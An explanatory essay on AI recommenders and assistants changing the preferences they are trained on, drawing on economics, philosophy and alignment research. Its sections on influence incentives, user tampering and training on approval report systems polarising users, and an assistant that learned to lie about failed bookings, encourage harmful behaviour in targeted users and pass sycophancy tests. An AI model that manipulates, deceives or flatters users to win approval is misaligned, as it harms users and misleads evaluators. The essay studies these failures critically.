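# Discounting preferences that an AI system has itself shaped

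## How a system comes to shape the preferences it serves

Recommender systems choose which videos, songs, posts or products to show people, and AI assistants answer questions and carry out tasks. Developers build both to give people what they prefer. Both can also change what people prefer, and developers may then train the next version on the changed preferences, or combine them with other people's to reach one decision for everyone. Discounting such a preference means giving it less weight because the system helped cause it. Whether to do this depends on whether the origin of a preference can determine how much it should count.

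A video feed can change the tastes it is trained to predict. Suppose a woman who has never thought about cave diving gets a few cave-diving clips because people with similar viewing records watched them. She watches one, then several more, and after some weeks she looks forward to them. The company uses her clicks to help train the next version of the feed, which correctly predicts that she likes cave diving and shows her more of it. The company measures the feed by the share of recommendations that people watch, so by that measure the feed has improved. Some of the improvement may come from better prediction of her tastes, but the rest comes from her tastes having moved towards what the feed was already showing. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) makes the general point that once interaction with a system helps to form preferences, the system becomes part of the process that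 generates its own target.

### Preferences, shifts and baselines

A preference is a person's disposition to rank or choose some options over others. In mathematical models, it is a hidden quantity that researchers infer from choices or ratings.

An induced preference shift is the difference between the preferences people have after dealing with a system and those they would have had under a stated baseline. The size of the shift depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose the woman picked cave diving in 1 of every 10 free choices at the start and picks it in 6 of 10 a year later. A friend of hers took up the sport during that year, so the woman would have reached 3 in 10 even without the feed. With a feed that showed videos at random, she would have reached 4 in 10. If her choices track her preferences, the shift is 5 in 10 relative to her starting preferences, 3 in 10 relative to a year without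 the feed, and 2 in 10 relative to a year with the random feed. The starting point is the easiest baseline to record, but using it attributes the friend's influence to the feed. The other two baselines exclude that influence, but researchers have to estimate them because they describe a year that never happened.

A change in what someone chooses need not be a change in what she prefers. Her beliefs may have changed instead. Somebody who has always liked slow guitar music and finds a new guitarist through a music service will choose differently afterwards with the same taste as before. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, note that some of what people loosely call preference construction may be of this sort: the user learns about the items, and can then apply preferences that were already well formed. Kanwal and Tran keep the two apart in their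 formal model:

$$(x_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) \sim P(\cdot \mid x_t, \theta_t, b_t, a_t, m_t)$$

Here $x$ is the state of the world, $\theta$ the person's preferences, $b$ her beliefs about the world, $a$ the system's action and $m$ the way the system presents options or asks for input. The formula gives the probabilities of the next world, preferences and beliefs, given the present ones and what the system does. An action can therefore change $b$ without changing $\theta$. Beliefs and preferences are harder to separate in data than in the formula, because both are hidden and the system has to infer them from the same record of behaviour.

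Moods and habits raise the same difficulty. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which altering the posts they saw changed the emotions they expressed. That is good evidence of influence, but a gloomier post does not show that its author wants different things from life. Similarly, a habit can keep a person opening an app that she would happily trade for something else. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) define a preference more broadly, as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that brings about a sense of liking or disliking. This includes emotional reactions and habits. Under their definition, systems change preferences more often, and many of the changes are shallow.

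### How systems learn from clicks and ratings

Many recommenders represent each user and each item as a list of numbers and multiply the two lists to get a score for how well they match. Developers fit the numbers to past clicks, views and purchases by the user and by people who behave similarly. The system then shows the items with the highest scores. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) models the full cycle, in which the recommender scores the items and offers a short ranked list, the user picks from the list or chooses independently among items she already knows, and the recommender retrains on these choices.

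*Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) distinguishes two loops in this cycle. In the first, the model retrains on users' reactions to its own recommendations. Because only recommended items collect feedback, the data become skewed even if users' tastes never change. In the second, users' preferences change in response to what the system recommends. A company cannot tell from a rising click rate alone which loop is at work, and only the second involves a preference that anyone might want to discount.

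Assistants learn from ratings more than from clicks. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a program that predicts which answer people would choose. They then adjust the assistant so that its answers score highly on the reward model. The assistant can also shape the preferences of the people who rate it, though more slowly. Raters who have spent a year reading its confident, tidy answers may come to think that good answers are confident and tidy.

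Both methods need a choice model, an assumed rule that links hidden preferences to observed choices. The most common one in this field, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, makes the probability of a choice $c$ proportional to the exponential of its expected utility:

$$P(c) \propto \exp(\beta\, E[U(c)])$$

$U$ is the value the person places on the outcome, and $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks what she values. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows she almost always takes the better option. With two options whose utilities differ by 1 and $\beta = 1$, she takes the better one about 73% of the time. If the share later rises to 95%, her preference may have become three times as strong, or it may be unchanged while $\beta$ has tripled, say because the interface has become easier to use. The formula fits both explanations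 equally well, so any claim that a system shifted someone's preferences depends on an assumption about how she chooses.

### Cause and servant at once

People change one another's tastes all the time. If a friend talks a woman into cave diving and a video feed then finds her good clips, her satisfaction is decent evidence that the feed works. This is true even if the friend lied to her about the dangers, though she would then have a complaint against the friend. If the feed itself produced the taste, her satisfaction is much weaker evidence, because a feed that is good at finding what she wants would get the same satisfaction score as one that is good at making her want what it already has.

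The economist John Kenneth Galbraith made this argument against manufacturers long before recommender systems existed. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society* (1958), he granted that a society may do well to satisfy wants even if their origins are bizarre, frivolous or immoral. He objected only when the process of satisfying a want also creates it. A producer who creates a want through advertising and then fills it cannot cite that want as proof that the production was needed. Galbraith compared economists who ignored this to a humanitarian who begs passers-by to fund more hospital beds but refuses to notice that the town doctor is running over pedestrians to keep the beds full.

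Galbraith's comparison of producers who create wants to a doctor who runs down pedestrians to keep a hospital full is better than he may have intended. The doctor's conduct discredits the occupancy figures, but the injured pedestrians still need the beds. Similarly, satisfying a want that a producer created is poor evidence in the producer's favour, but it takes a further argument to show that the want matters less to the person who has it. Galbraith drew that conclusion too, claiming that wants which advertising can create are not very urgent.

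People can also stop wanting what they don't expect to get. Elster (1986), in *The Market and the Forum*, uses the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Judging by his preferences, the fox loses nothing if the grapes are kept from him, but he has those preferences only because he expected to go without. The same thing happens when a feed never offers a viewer opera and its operators later cite her lack of interest as a reason to leave it out.

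*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for a danger in personalised assistants. Over a long interaction, the system's own objectives become the user's preferences, so serving those objectives looks like serving the user. This can happen without any engineer planning it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) summarises earlier formal work in which a recommender can gain an incentive to move users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

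### One person's preferences and many people's

This problem arises both when preferences are used to train a system and when they are aggregated, and it harms different people in each case. In training, developers fit a system to a user's choices or ratings. If the system has shifted her preferences, the consequences fall mostly on her, because she gets more of what she has come to like. In aggregation, somebody combines many people's preferences into a single decision, such as a rule that an assistant will follow with everyone or a plan for a city's streets.

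Suppose that 100 residents vote on closing a street to cars and that 46 are in favour. An assistant that most of them consult changes the minds of six opponents, and the closure passes by 52 to 48. The 48 lose because the assistant influenced their neighbours, though their own views never changed. Elster gives a reason to treat this case more strictly. Letting consumers have what they choose is acceptable to the extent that the choice affects only the chooser. A citizen's choice affects other people, who may fairly object if the preferences behind it are defective. Someone could therefore accept leaving the woman to her cave-diving videos and still want to investigate the vote.

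In practice the two uses overlap. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that applied alignment methods typically pool the judgements of many individuals, so training an assistant on human ratings is already a kind of aggregation. Boutilier and colleagues want recommender designers to write down a social choice function, a rule for trading off the interests of different users and creators. They add that the framework gives no guidance on which trade-offs are right. It also gives no guidance on how to treat a preference that the recommender itself produced.

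### Every preference has causes

An origin-based test decides whether a preference counts by how it came about, regardless of what the preference is for. Elster separates a desire's origin from its content. He notes that a drive to be like other people can give someone admirable desires that are still not autonomous, and he sees no way to rule out in advance that a person might be autonomously spiteful.

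The simplest origin-based test for AI would disregard every preference that the system caused. The economist Friedrich Hayek made what is still the main objection to such a test in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961), a reply to Galbraith. Hayek accepted that production creates wants. He thought innate wants are probably limited to food, shelter and sex, and that people learn to desire everything else by seeing others enjoy it. Nobody felt a need for novels before somebody wrote them, and schools try to give children a taste for literature. If a want counts for little whenever its own supply created it, then literature, music and painting are worth little. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) similarly models individual preferences as mostly the product of social influences.

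All preferences have causes, so a preference cannot be discounted simply because something caused it. Nor is it enough that the system both shaped the preference and serves it, because a piano teacher also creates a taste and then earns a living by serving it. Anyone who wants to discount the preferences the feed shaped in the woman, but not the piano pupil's love of Schubert, has to name some further difference between them.

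Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers will want. He thought no producer could, because each competes with all the others and consumers learn far more from the example of other people. A personalised feed comes closer to determining what people want than an advertiser did in 1961, because it selects much of what a person sees on a platform, records her response to each item and adjusts the next selection. But it still has competitors, its users still learn from other people, and how far it determines what they want is an empirical question.

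Hayek showed that learning a preference from a culture does not discredit it, but other causes might. It is hard to say which ones do. Elster tried, but could offer only a list of suspect processes, including adaptation to what is possible, conformity and an obsession with novelty. He called his own general formula, that irrelevant causes must not have shaped the preference, "singularly unhelpful". Others consider whether a desire would last rather than how it arose. The philosopher Richard Brandt, for example, asked whether it would survive full and vivid information.

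### Taking preferences as given

For a long time, the theories that AI developers borrowed did not consider how people came to hold their preferences. Kenneth Arrow's *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950) set the pattern for social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective one. His social welfare function takes each person's ranking of the options, $R_1, \ldots, R_n$, and returns a ranking for society, $R$. The function does not take the history of a ranking as an input, so two towns with identical rankings get identical results, even if the people in one town adopted their rankings from the system that combines them.

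Arrow acknowledged in the same paper that deciding which preferences are relevant is itself a value judgement. In his later book, he assumed that the decision process cannot alter individual values. He called this the standard view in economics and named economists who thought it unrealistic. He warned that if the method of choosing can change people's values, it becomes much harder to say what makes one method better than another. Welfare economists also took preferences as given, and they had a good reason. As *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) observes, relying on people's preferences lets economists avoid judging what a good life is and so protects pluralism, but the assumptions behind this approach become fragile when AI systems shape the preferences they observe.

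In 2022 Franklin and colleagues called for a joint research effort, Preference Science, to study how AI changes what people prefer. They argued that recommenders demonstrably change what people do, and that behaviour and preference cause each other, so a system built to steer clicks will tend to change tastes as a side effect. They therefore called any attempt to align AI with human preferences "futile" unless it acknowledges that AI can change them. They addressed psychologists, economists, philosophers and lawyers as much as developers, and asked for experiments that mainly measure preference, since earlier work had mostly measured behaviour.

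Franklin and colleagues also asked researchers to record two things that click data leave out. The first is meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have, such as a prejudiced person's wish to be rid of the prejudice. The second is how a preference was acquired, since people may accept a new taste that they acquired by learning but reject the same taste if it came by subliminal means. Franklin and colleagues distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation, and leave it to the new science to work out when a change is acceptable.

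## Why training on user feedback can reward changing the user

A recommender that earns a point for every click can raise its score by finding videos a viewer already likes or by turning her into someone who clicks more. A learning algorithm trained to increase this score can therefore end up changing her, even though its objective doesn't mention influence. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a formal model for working out when this happens.

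### A decision model in which the person can change

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process. At each step, a system observes the state of the world, takes an action and receives a reward, and the action affects which state comes next. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over a given number of steps, called the horizon. The reward rule is assumed to stay fixed throughout, which is more reasonable for chess than for people, whose preferences can change.

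Carroll and colleagues let that rule change. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

$S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. $\Theta$ is the set of conditions the person might be in. Each condition $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, which scores every action as the person would score it in that condition. $T$ gives the probabilities of the next state and the next $\theta$, given the current state, $\theta$ and action. Unlike Kanwal and Tran's formula, this one combines beliefs and preferences in $\theta$, along with moods and anything else that affects the person's scores, so a change in $\theta$ is not always a change in preference.

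Since the same action can get different scores from different versions of the person, somebody has to decide whose scores to add up. A recommender trained on clicks settles this by default. Each click comes from the person as she is at that moment, so the system maximises what Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward:

$$\mathbb{E}[r_0 + r_1 + \cdots + r_{H-1}], \qquad r_t = R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t)$$

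$H$ is the horizon and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The subscript $\theta_t$ means that the person as she is at step $t$ scores that step.

A policy influences a person if it changes the probabilities of how her conditions evolve, compared with a baseline policy of doing nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is best under that objective influences her. This definition includes influence that is only a side effect. For example, an objective that rewarded only random behaviour would create an influence incentive if random behaviour happened to change people. Some earlier definitions included only influence that is a means to more reward.

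### Bob and the conspiracy videos

Bob can be in a natural condition or an influenced one, in which he is a conspiracy theorist. At each step, a system either shows him conspiracy videos, which puts him in the influenced condition, or does nothing, which keeps him in the natural condition or returns him to it. Bob rates being shown the videos -100 in his natural condition and +100 in his influenced one.

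Carroll and colleagues also give a second example with the same mathematical structure, in which doing nothing earns 10 points a step from the person in her original condition. With that value for Bob, the totals are:

| Horizon | Show the videos at every step | Do nothing at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | -100 | 10 |
| 2 steps | 0 | 20 |
| 3 steps | 100 | 30 |
| 4 steps | 200 | 40 |

From three steps on, the best policy is always to show the videos. If doing nothing earned 0, the two policies would tie at two steps, and showing the videos would still be better from three. Bob objects once, but his later approval outweighs that objection, and he approves only because the system ignored it.

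Philosophers dispute whether it makes sense to compare the points Bob awards before his conversion with those he awards after it. A defender of real-time reward would have to assume that it does in order to argue that, if the numbers are right, the conversion is good for Bob on the whole. Carroll and colleagues add that the scores would change if each version of Bob knew about the other. The natural Bob could object with a score of -1,000 to outweigh the later approval, and the influenced Bob could then raise his own score.

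The second example is about Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. She does not want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. After it nudges her, she is energised and wants it to do so even when she is tired. Many people who would leave Bob alone would be inclined to nudge Diana, although some would call that paternalistic. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure alone may not identify the right behaviour. The example is also a problem for the simplest origin-based test, which checks only whether the system caused a preference. The system caused both Diana's and Bob's new preferences, so the test has to treat them alike.

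### When influence pays

Bob's case does not depend on unusual numbers. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for a simplified setting in which the person has two conditions, original and new. A particular action in some reachable state moves her to the new condition for good, and nothing happens by chance. (Bob can change back, so he falls just outside this setting, but the arithmetic is similar.) Write $\bar r(\pi, s, \theta)$ for the average real-time reward per step that policy $\pi$ earns in the long run, starting from state $s$ and condition $\theta$. Theorem 1 then concerns any case in which some policy $\pi$ satisfies

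$$\bar r(\pi, s', \theta_{\text{new}}) - \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_0} \bar r(\pi', s_0, \theta_{\text{original}}) > \epsilon$$

for a positive margin $\epsilon$. Here $s_0$ is the starting state, $s'$ is the state just after the influence, and $\Pi_0$ is the set of policies that never change the person. Whenever the condition holds, real-time reward creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon. In words, if the system can earn more per step from the changed person than it could ever earn from the unchanged one, changing her eventually pays.

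Training on user feedback can reward changing the user because the system loses reward once and gains it at every later step. Suppose that changing a viewer lowers the system's reward by 110 points at the first step and raises it by just 1 point at each step afterwards. The total gain first exceeds the loss at step 112, which a feed making 50 recommendations a day would reach on the third day.

A short horizon rules out some influence, but it can also hide the harm that influence does later. A system that trains over five steps cannot learn a campaign of persuasion that takes ten. A short horizon also leaves less time for influence to increase reward, which is why a system with a horizon of one step does not influence the natural Bob. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, however, a clickbait headline gets more immediate reward than ordinary news but leaves the user disillusioned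 and less responsive to later recommendations. A recommender that plans one step ahead always gives a trusting user clickbait, while one that plans two or more steps ahead chooses the news. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

A longer horizon that removes clickbait may make it worthwhile to build addictive habits. Carroll and colleagues construct an artificial case in which influence is best exactly when the horizon is odd. They conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove all influence incentives. They also compare eight objectives that differ in whose scores they use, and find problems with each.

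### Whether learning algorithms find the incentive

An influence incentive is a property of an objective and its environment. A trained system may never act on it, and if it does, real people may not respond as they do in the model. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) distinguish three stages. An incentive is present if some behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed if the algorithm would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the trained system behaves that way.

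Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own behaviour. A recommender can cause it by changing what its users like, or by driving some users away so that those who remain are easier to predict. Both can raise accuracy, but only the first changes anyone's preferences.

Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with several types of user. At each step, a user arrived, with loyal types more likely to appear. The recommender chose an article for the top position, and the user clicked on an article according to her interests. Her interest in the topic of the top article then rose, and her type's loyalty rose or fell depending on how much that type liked the article. The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks. The researchers ran 20 trials without population-based training and 20 with it. In the trials with it, they trained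 20 copies of the recommender in parallel and replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best every 10 steps.

Population-based training made the recommenders more accurate in less time. It also made users' interests shift faster and further, and the mix of users shift faster. After a few hundred steps, the whole audience typically consisted of one type of user. Among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, the method produced more shift than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. Below that level, it produced less. The experiment shows that changing the training method can increase the shift even when the measure of success stays the same. It doesn't show that news sites change their readers, because the researchers built the shift into the environment.

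The same paper shows that short horizons can fail to prevent this. In a small test game, cooperating lost the learner half a point immediately but gained it a full point at the next step. Krueger and colleagues set a standard algorithm, Q-learning, to ignore all future reward, so it should have learned never to cooperate. In 3 of 5 runs, it cooperated 80 to 90% of the time. The learner tended to repeat its previous action, so it was often cooperating when the reward for earlier cooperation arrived. One remedy, rotating learners among copies of the environment so that none benefits from its own earlier actions, largely worked in the small tests but failed on the simulated news site.

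Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied recommenders that plan ahead. They define user tampering by how a recommendation leads to reward, which can happen directly, by getting a click, or indirectly, by changing the user's hidden interests and so her later clicks. Tampering is learnable if the system can increase its expected reward by the indirect route. The system exploits it if its policy differs from the one the same training would have produced had recommendations not affected later preferences.

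Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a Q-learning recommender that made 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It trained on five users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. The strongly left-wing user initially clicked on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Drawing on studies of polarisation on social media, Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that seeing articles from the opposing side would make users click on more articles from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%.

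With left-wing users, the recommender learned what they liked during roughly the first quarter of the session. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, before showing left-wing ones in the second half. With the strongly left-wing user, it lost about 2 clicks by showing seven or eight right-wing articles, but 15 left-wing articles would bring about 11 clicks at the ceiling instead of 6. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not use this strategy with the centrist because his preferences would not move.

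A simple rule that recommended at random for ten steps and then stuck with the most successful source earned a similar total. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the polarising policy when a harmless one was nearly as good. The result is also mildly encouraging, since a company that banned the polarising phase would have lost little. Like Krueger and colleagues in their experiment, Kasirzadeh and Evans decided in advance how users would react. They also use the words preferences, opinions, beliefs and interests interchangeably, so their simulation cannot distinguish changes in taste from changes in belief.

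### Assistants trained on approval

People usually rate an assistant's answer after reading it, when it may already have affected them. Carroll and colleagues therefore liken standard reinforcement learning from human feedback to an objective that uses only the person's final scores. Under that objective, a system has an incentive to influence the user even if it plans only one step ahead. In their example, Bob scores a video after it has converted him, so the objective ignores his earlier objection.

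In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what language models learn from such ratings. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to behave safely, and repeatedly retrained it on its own conversations. Other language models played the users and supplied the equivalent of a thumbs up or down. The researchers used four settings:

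- **Therapy-style conversations.** Users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug use or violence, and the assistant learned to encourage them.
- **Booking.** The booking tool failed, and users disliked hearing about the error. The assistant learned to claim success or to talk them out of the trip.
- **Advice.** Users were unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking, and rated the assistant higher if they went ahead and enjoyed it. The assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more of them went ahead.
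- **Politics.** The assistant learned to agree strongly with whatever view a user's question implied, however extreme.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then set only 2% of users to reward harmful encouragement. The assistant learned to recognise these users from their background information and gave it to them, while it treated the rest properly. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no different from before training. Mixing in safety data did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even at 75% of the training material. It worked better to filter out conversations that another model judged harmful, but in the booking setting the assistant then made subtler attempts to put users off the trip instead of lying about the booking.

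No real people took part. Williams and colleagues argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users would give similar feedback. They cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead human evaluators. In Williams's experiments, conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Longer conversations of up to ten exchanges made training unstable and did not clearly increase the harm.

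Few of the learned behaviours changed what users wanted. The therapy users already wanted encouragement, and the booking users ended up with false beliefs. The advice setting comes closest, since the assistant changed what users chose to do, but it did so by withholding information. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training on approval rewards any means of getting approval that works, but it barely tests one of those means, changing what people want.

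### What later work on sycophancy adds

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, has since become the best-studied result of training on approval. A sycophantic assistant moves towards the user's view, so sycophancy does not itself shift the user's preferences, though it may entrench a view the user would otherwise have dropped. Sycophancy is widespread. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites tests of 11 models by Cheng and colleagues, in which the models protected users' self-image 45 percentage points more than humans did, on average. In 48% of cases, the models supported whichever side of a moral conflict the user took.

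*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the conditions under which training increases sycophancy. Training shifts a model towards answers with high predicted reward by multiplying each answer's probability by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescaling, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the training pressure (not the reliability of choice, as in the choice model). Suppose a user states a false belief and the untrained model agrees 30% of the time. If agreeing earns a reward of 1 and correcting earns 0, the trained model agrees 54% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 76% at $\beta = 2$.

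When training optimises weakly for reward, agreement with false beliefs rises if agreeing answers receive higher rewards than corrections on average. Strong optimisation gives extra weight to the very highest rewards, so a few highly rated flattering answers can increase agreement even when corrections receive higher rewards on average. If the model almost never agrees with false beliefs before training, there is little for training to amplify. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that agreeing answers often received higher rewards and that this changed the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried.

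Whether people's ratings favour agreement is less clear. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, graded responses in three sets of human judgements by how far each response agreed with the user. The preferred response was more often the one that agreed more with the user, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and ties were the most common outcome. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreeing was therefore correct. They conclude that the data weaken the simple account in which raters prefer flattery and so train models to flatter.

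A small average gap still matters if training amplifies it, and the gap varies widely between datasets. When users made mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, the gap in favour of agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers. It was -2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. By Shapira and colleagues' analysis, a reward model that reproduced the Chatbot Arena pattern would push an assistant towards endorsing such claims, while one that reproduced the Community Alignment pattern would push it slightly away from endorsing them. The incentive therefore depends on who gives the feedback and what they are asked to judge.

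Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found sources of sycophancy other than human ratings. They trained a small model with an automated judge, using grading criteria that stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy. The model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when the criteria downplayed those values. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect; randomly chosen values raised inappropriate agreement in some cases and lowered it in others. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before her question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points without further training.

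## Measuring preference shifts caused by recommender systems

Krueger and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh and Evans, simulated readers and programmed their interests to shift. To find out whether real people's preferences shift, and by how much, researchers have to run experiments on real people. Most of the large experiments so far measure political attitudes or behaviour, which are related to preferences but distinct from them.

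### What a measurement needs

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a video feed gives people a taste for cave diving. She randomly assigns 2,000 new viewers, half to the personalised feed and half to a feed of random videos as a baseline. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average at the start. Friends, fashions and news stories then affect both groups, so any later difference between them beyond chance comes from the feeds.

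The researcher also needs a measure from outside the feed, because clicks depend on what the feed offers as well as on taste. A viewer who clicks on one diving clip in ten will click on about four if the feed offers 40, and on one at most if it offers five, even though her taste is the same. The researcher could instead show both groups the same list of ten films on a separate site. If 30% of the first group and 20% of the second pick the diving film, the shift is 10 percentage points.

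The exposure has to last long enough for a taste to form, and the researcher has to test again after it ends. She could give both groups the same feed for three months and then repeat the film choice. If the gap has shrunk from 10 points to 1, the personalised feed had mostly made people think about diving more for a while. If the gap is still 8 points, the feed had a more lasting effect on their preferences.

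### Ratings that follow the displayed rating

The most direct evidence about preferences comes from the laboratory. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013) reports three experiments in which people rated television programmes or jokes after seeing the ratings a recommender had supposedly predicted they would give. In an early version of the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode, and most saw a made-up prediction of either 1.5 or 4.5 out of 5. People's ratings moved towards the predictions they saw. The effect grew in proportion to the distortion in the prediction and depended on how reliable people thought the recommender was, so people were not simply echoing a number.

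This is good evidence that a recommender can change the ratings it later learns from. That change also makes the recommender look more accurate than it is. If a viewer would have given a programme 3 but gives it 3.4 after seeing a prediction of 4.5, the recorded error falls from 1.5 to 1.1.

It is harder to say whether the viewer liked the programme more. She may have enjoyed it more because she expected to, or she may have enjoyed it no more than she otherwise would have and used the displayed number to decide what a 3 means. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, a later laboratory study by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, found that graphical displays of the prediction distorted ratings less than numerical ones, though no display removed the distortion. The distortion arose partly because the prediction and the viewer's answer used compatible scales, and that part looks more like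 a change in reporting than in taste. People also rated the programmes immediately after viewing, so the experiments cannot show whether any extra liking lasted until the next day.

### Clicks can change when wants have not

Click records are cheaper than surveys and cover far more people, but they reflect both what a person wants and what the system offers her. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomised experiment on a platform that ran a temporary campaign for a socially useful purpose. The campaign raised engagement, and engagement stayed higher after it ended. The evidence suggests that the lasting increase came from the recommender, which learned from people's behaviour during the campaign and changed the mix of content in their feeds. An analyst with only the click data might conclude that the campaign had given people a lasting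 new interest.

This result complicates any follow-up, because the campaign kept affecting people's feeds after it ended, so the two groups were still seeing different content. A researcher who wants to know whether a taste has lasted must therefore show both groups the same content during the follow-up, or at least measure their choices from an identical list. The paper also suggests that platforms could use such interventions to discover latent preferences. Some users may have liked the promoted content all along but never had the chance to click on it.

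In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the recommender's contribution from the user's. They programmed bots to watch the videos that real users had watched. Some bots then kept following the real user's path, while others switched to a fixed rule, such as always clicking the top sidebar recommendation or picking a random homepage video. The difference between the two groups shows how the real users' viewing departed from what the recommender alone would have served. The bots that relied on recommendations got a more moderate selection than the real users did, which is evidence against the idea that the recommender was pushing people towards partisan extremes.

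Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewing patterns mostly reflect individual preferences. Their experiment with bots cannot determine whether real users acquired those preferences from earlier recommendations. Bots have no tastes to change, so the method measures only what the recommender offers. When a bot with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the sidebar recommendations stopped reflecting that history within about 30 videos. A person's taste might take much longer to fade, or not fade at all.

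### Experiments with political feeds

Experiments on people can test whether seeing different content changes their views, which studies using bots leave out. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on a site they built to resemble YouTube. They manipulated its recommendations to create "filter bubbles" and "rabbit holes", which had limited effects on participants' political views. Participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, so the experiments are good evidence against large, rapid shifts in views but provide little evidence about the effects of watching regularly for several years.

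Two studies from the 2020 US election lasted three months and used people's own accounts. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced the default algorithms on Facebook and Instagram with feeds that showed the newest posts first. People spent much less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of content, but their polarisation and other key political attitudes did not change significantly.

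Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut the share of content from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups from 53.7% to 36.2% for the treated half of 23,377 users. They found no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and belief in false claims. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each. (A shift of that size would take someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile.)

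Users' behaviour in this experiment again shows why clicks mislead. Treated users clicked on and reacted to like-minded content less in total because they saw less of it. When they did see it, they were more likely than the control group to engage with it. A company that counted only total clicks could have concluded that people were losing interest in like-minded content.

Other researchers have changed feeds without the platform's help, using browser extensions that reorder posts as a page loads. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; final version published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues targeted posts on X that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. For a week, they moved such posts down in some people's feeds and added more of them to others'. Of the 1,256 participants,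 those who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than their control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first is compatible with anything from 0.15 to 4.1 degrees.

Piccardi and colleagues took the 2.1 and 2.5 degree measurements in a survey outside the feed, the day after the experiment ended. When answering short questions within the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts had reported less anger and sadness, but the later survey, which covered emotions over the previous week, showed no significant difference. With only the in-feed questions, the researchers could have mistaken a passing mood for a lasting change.

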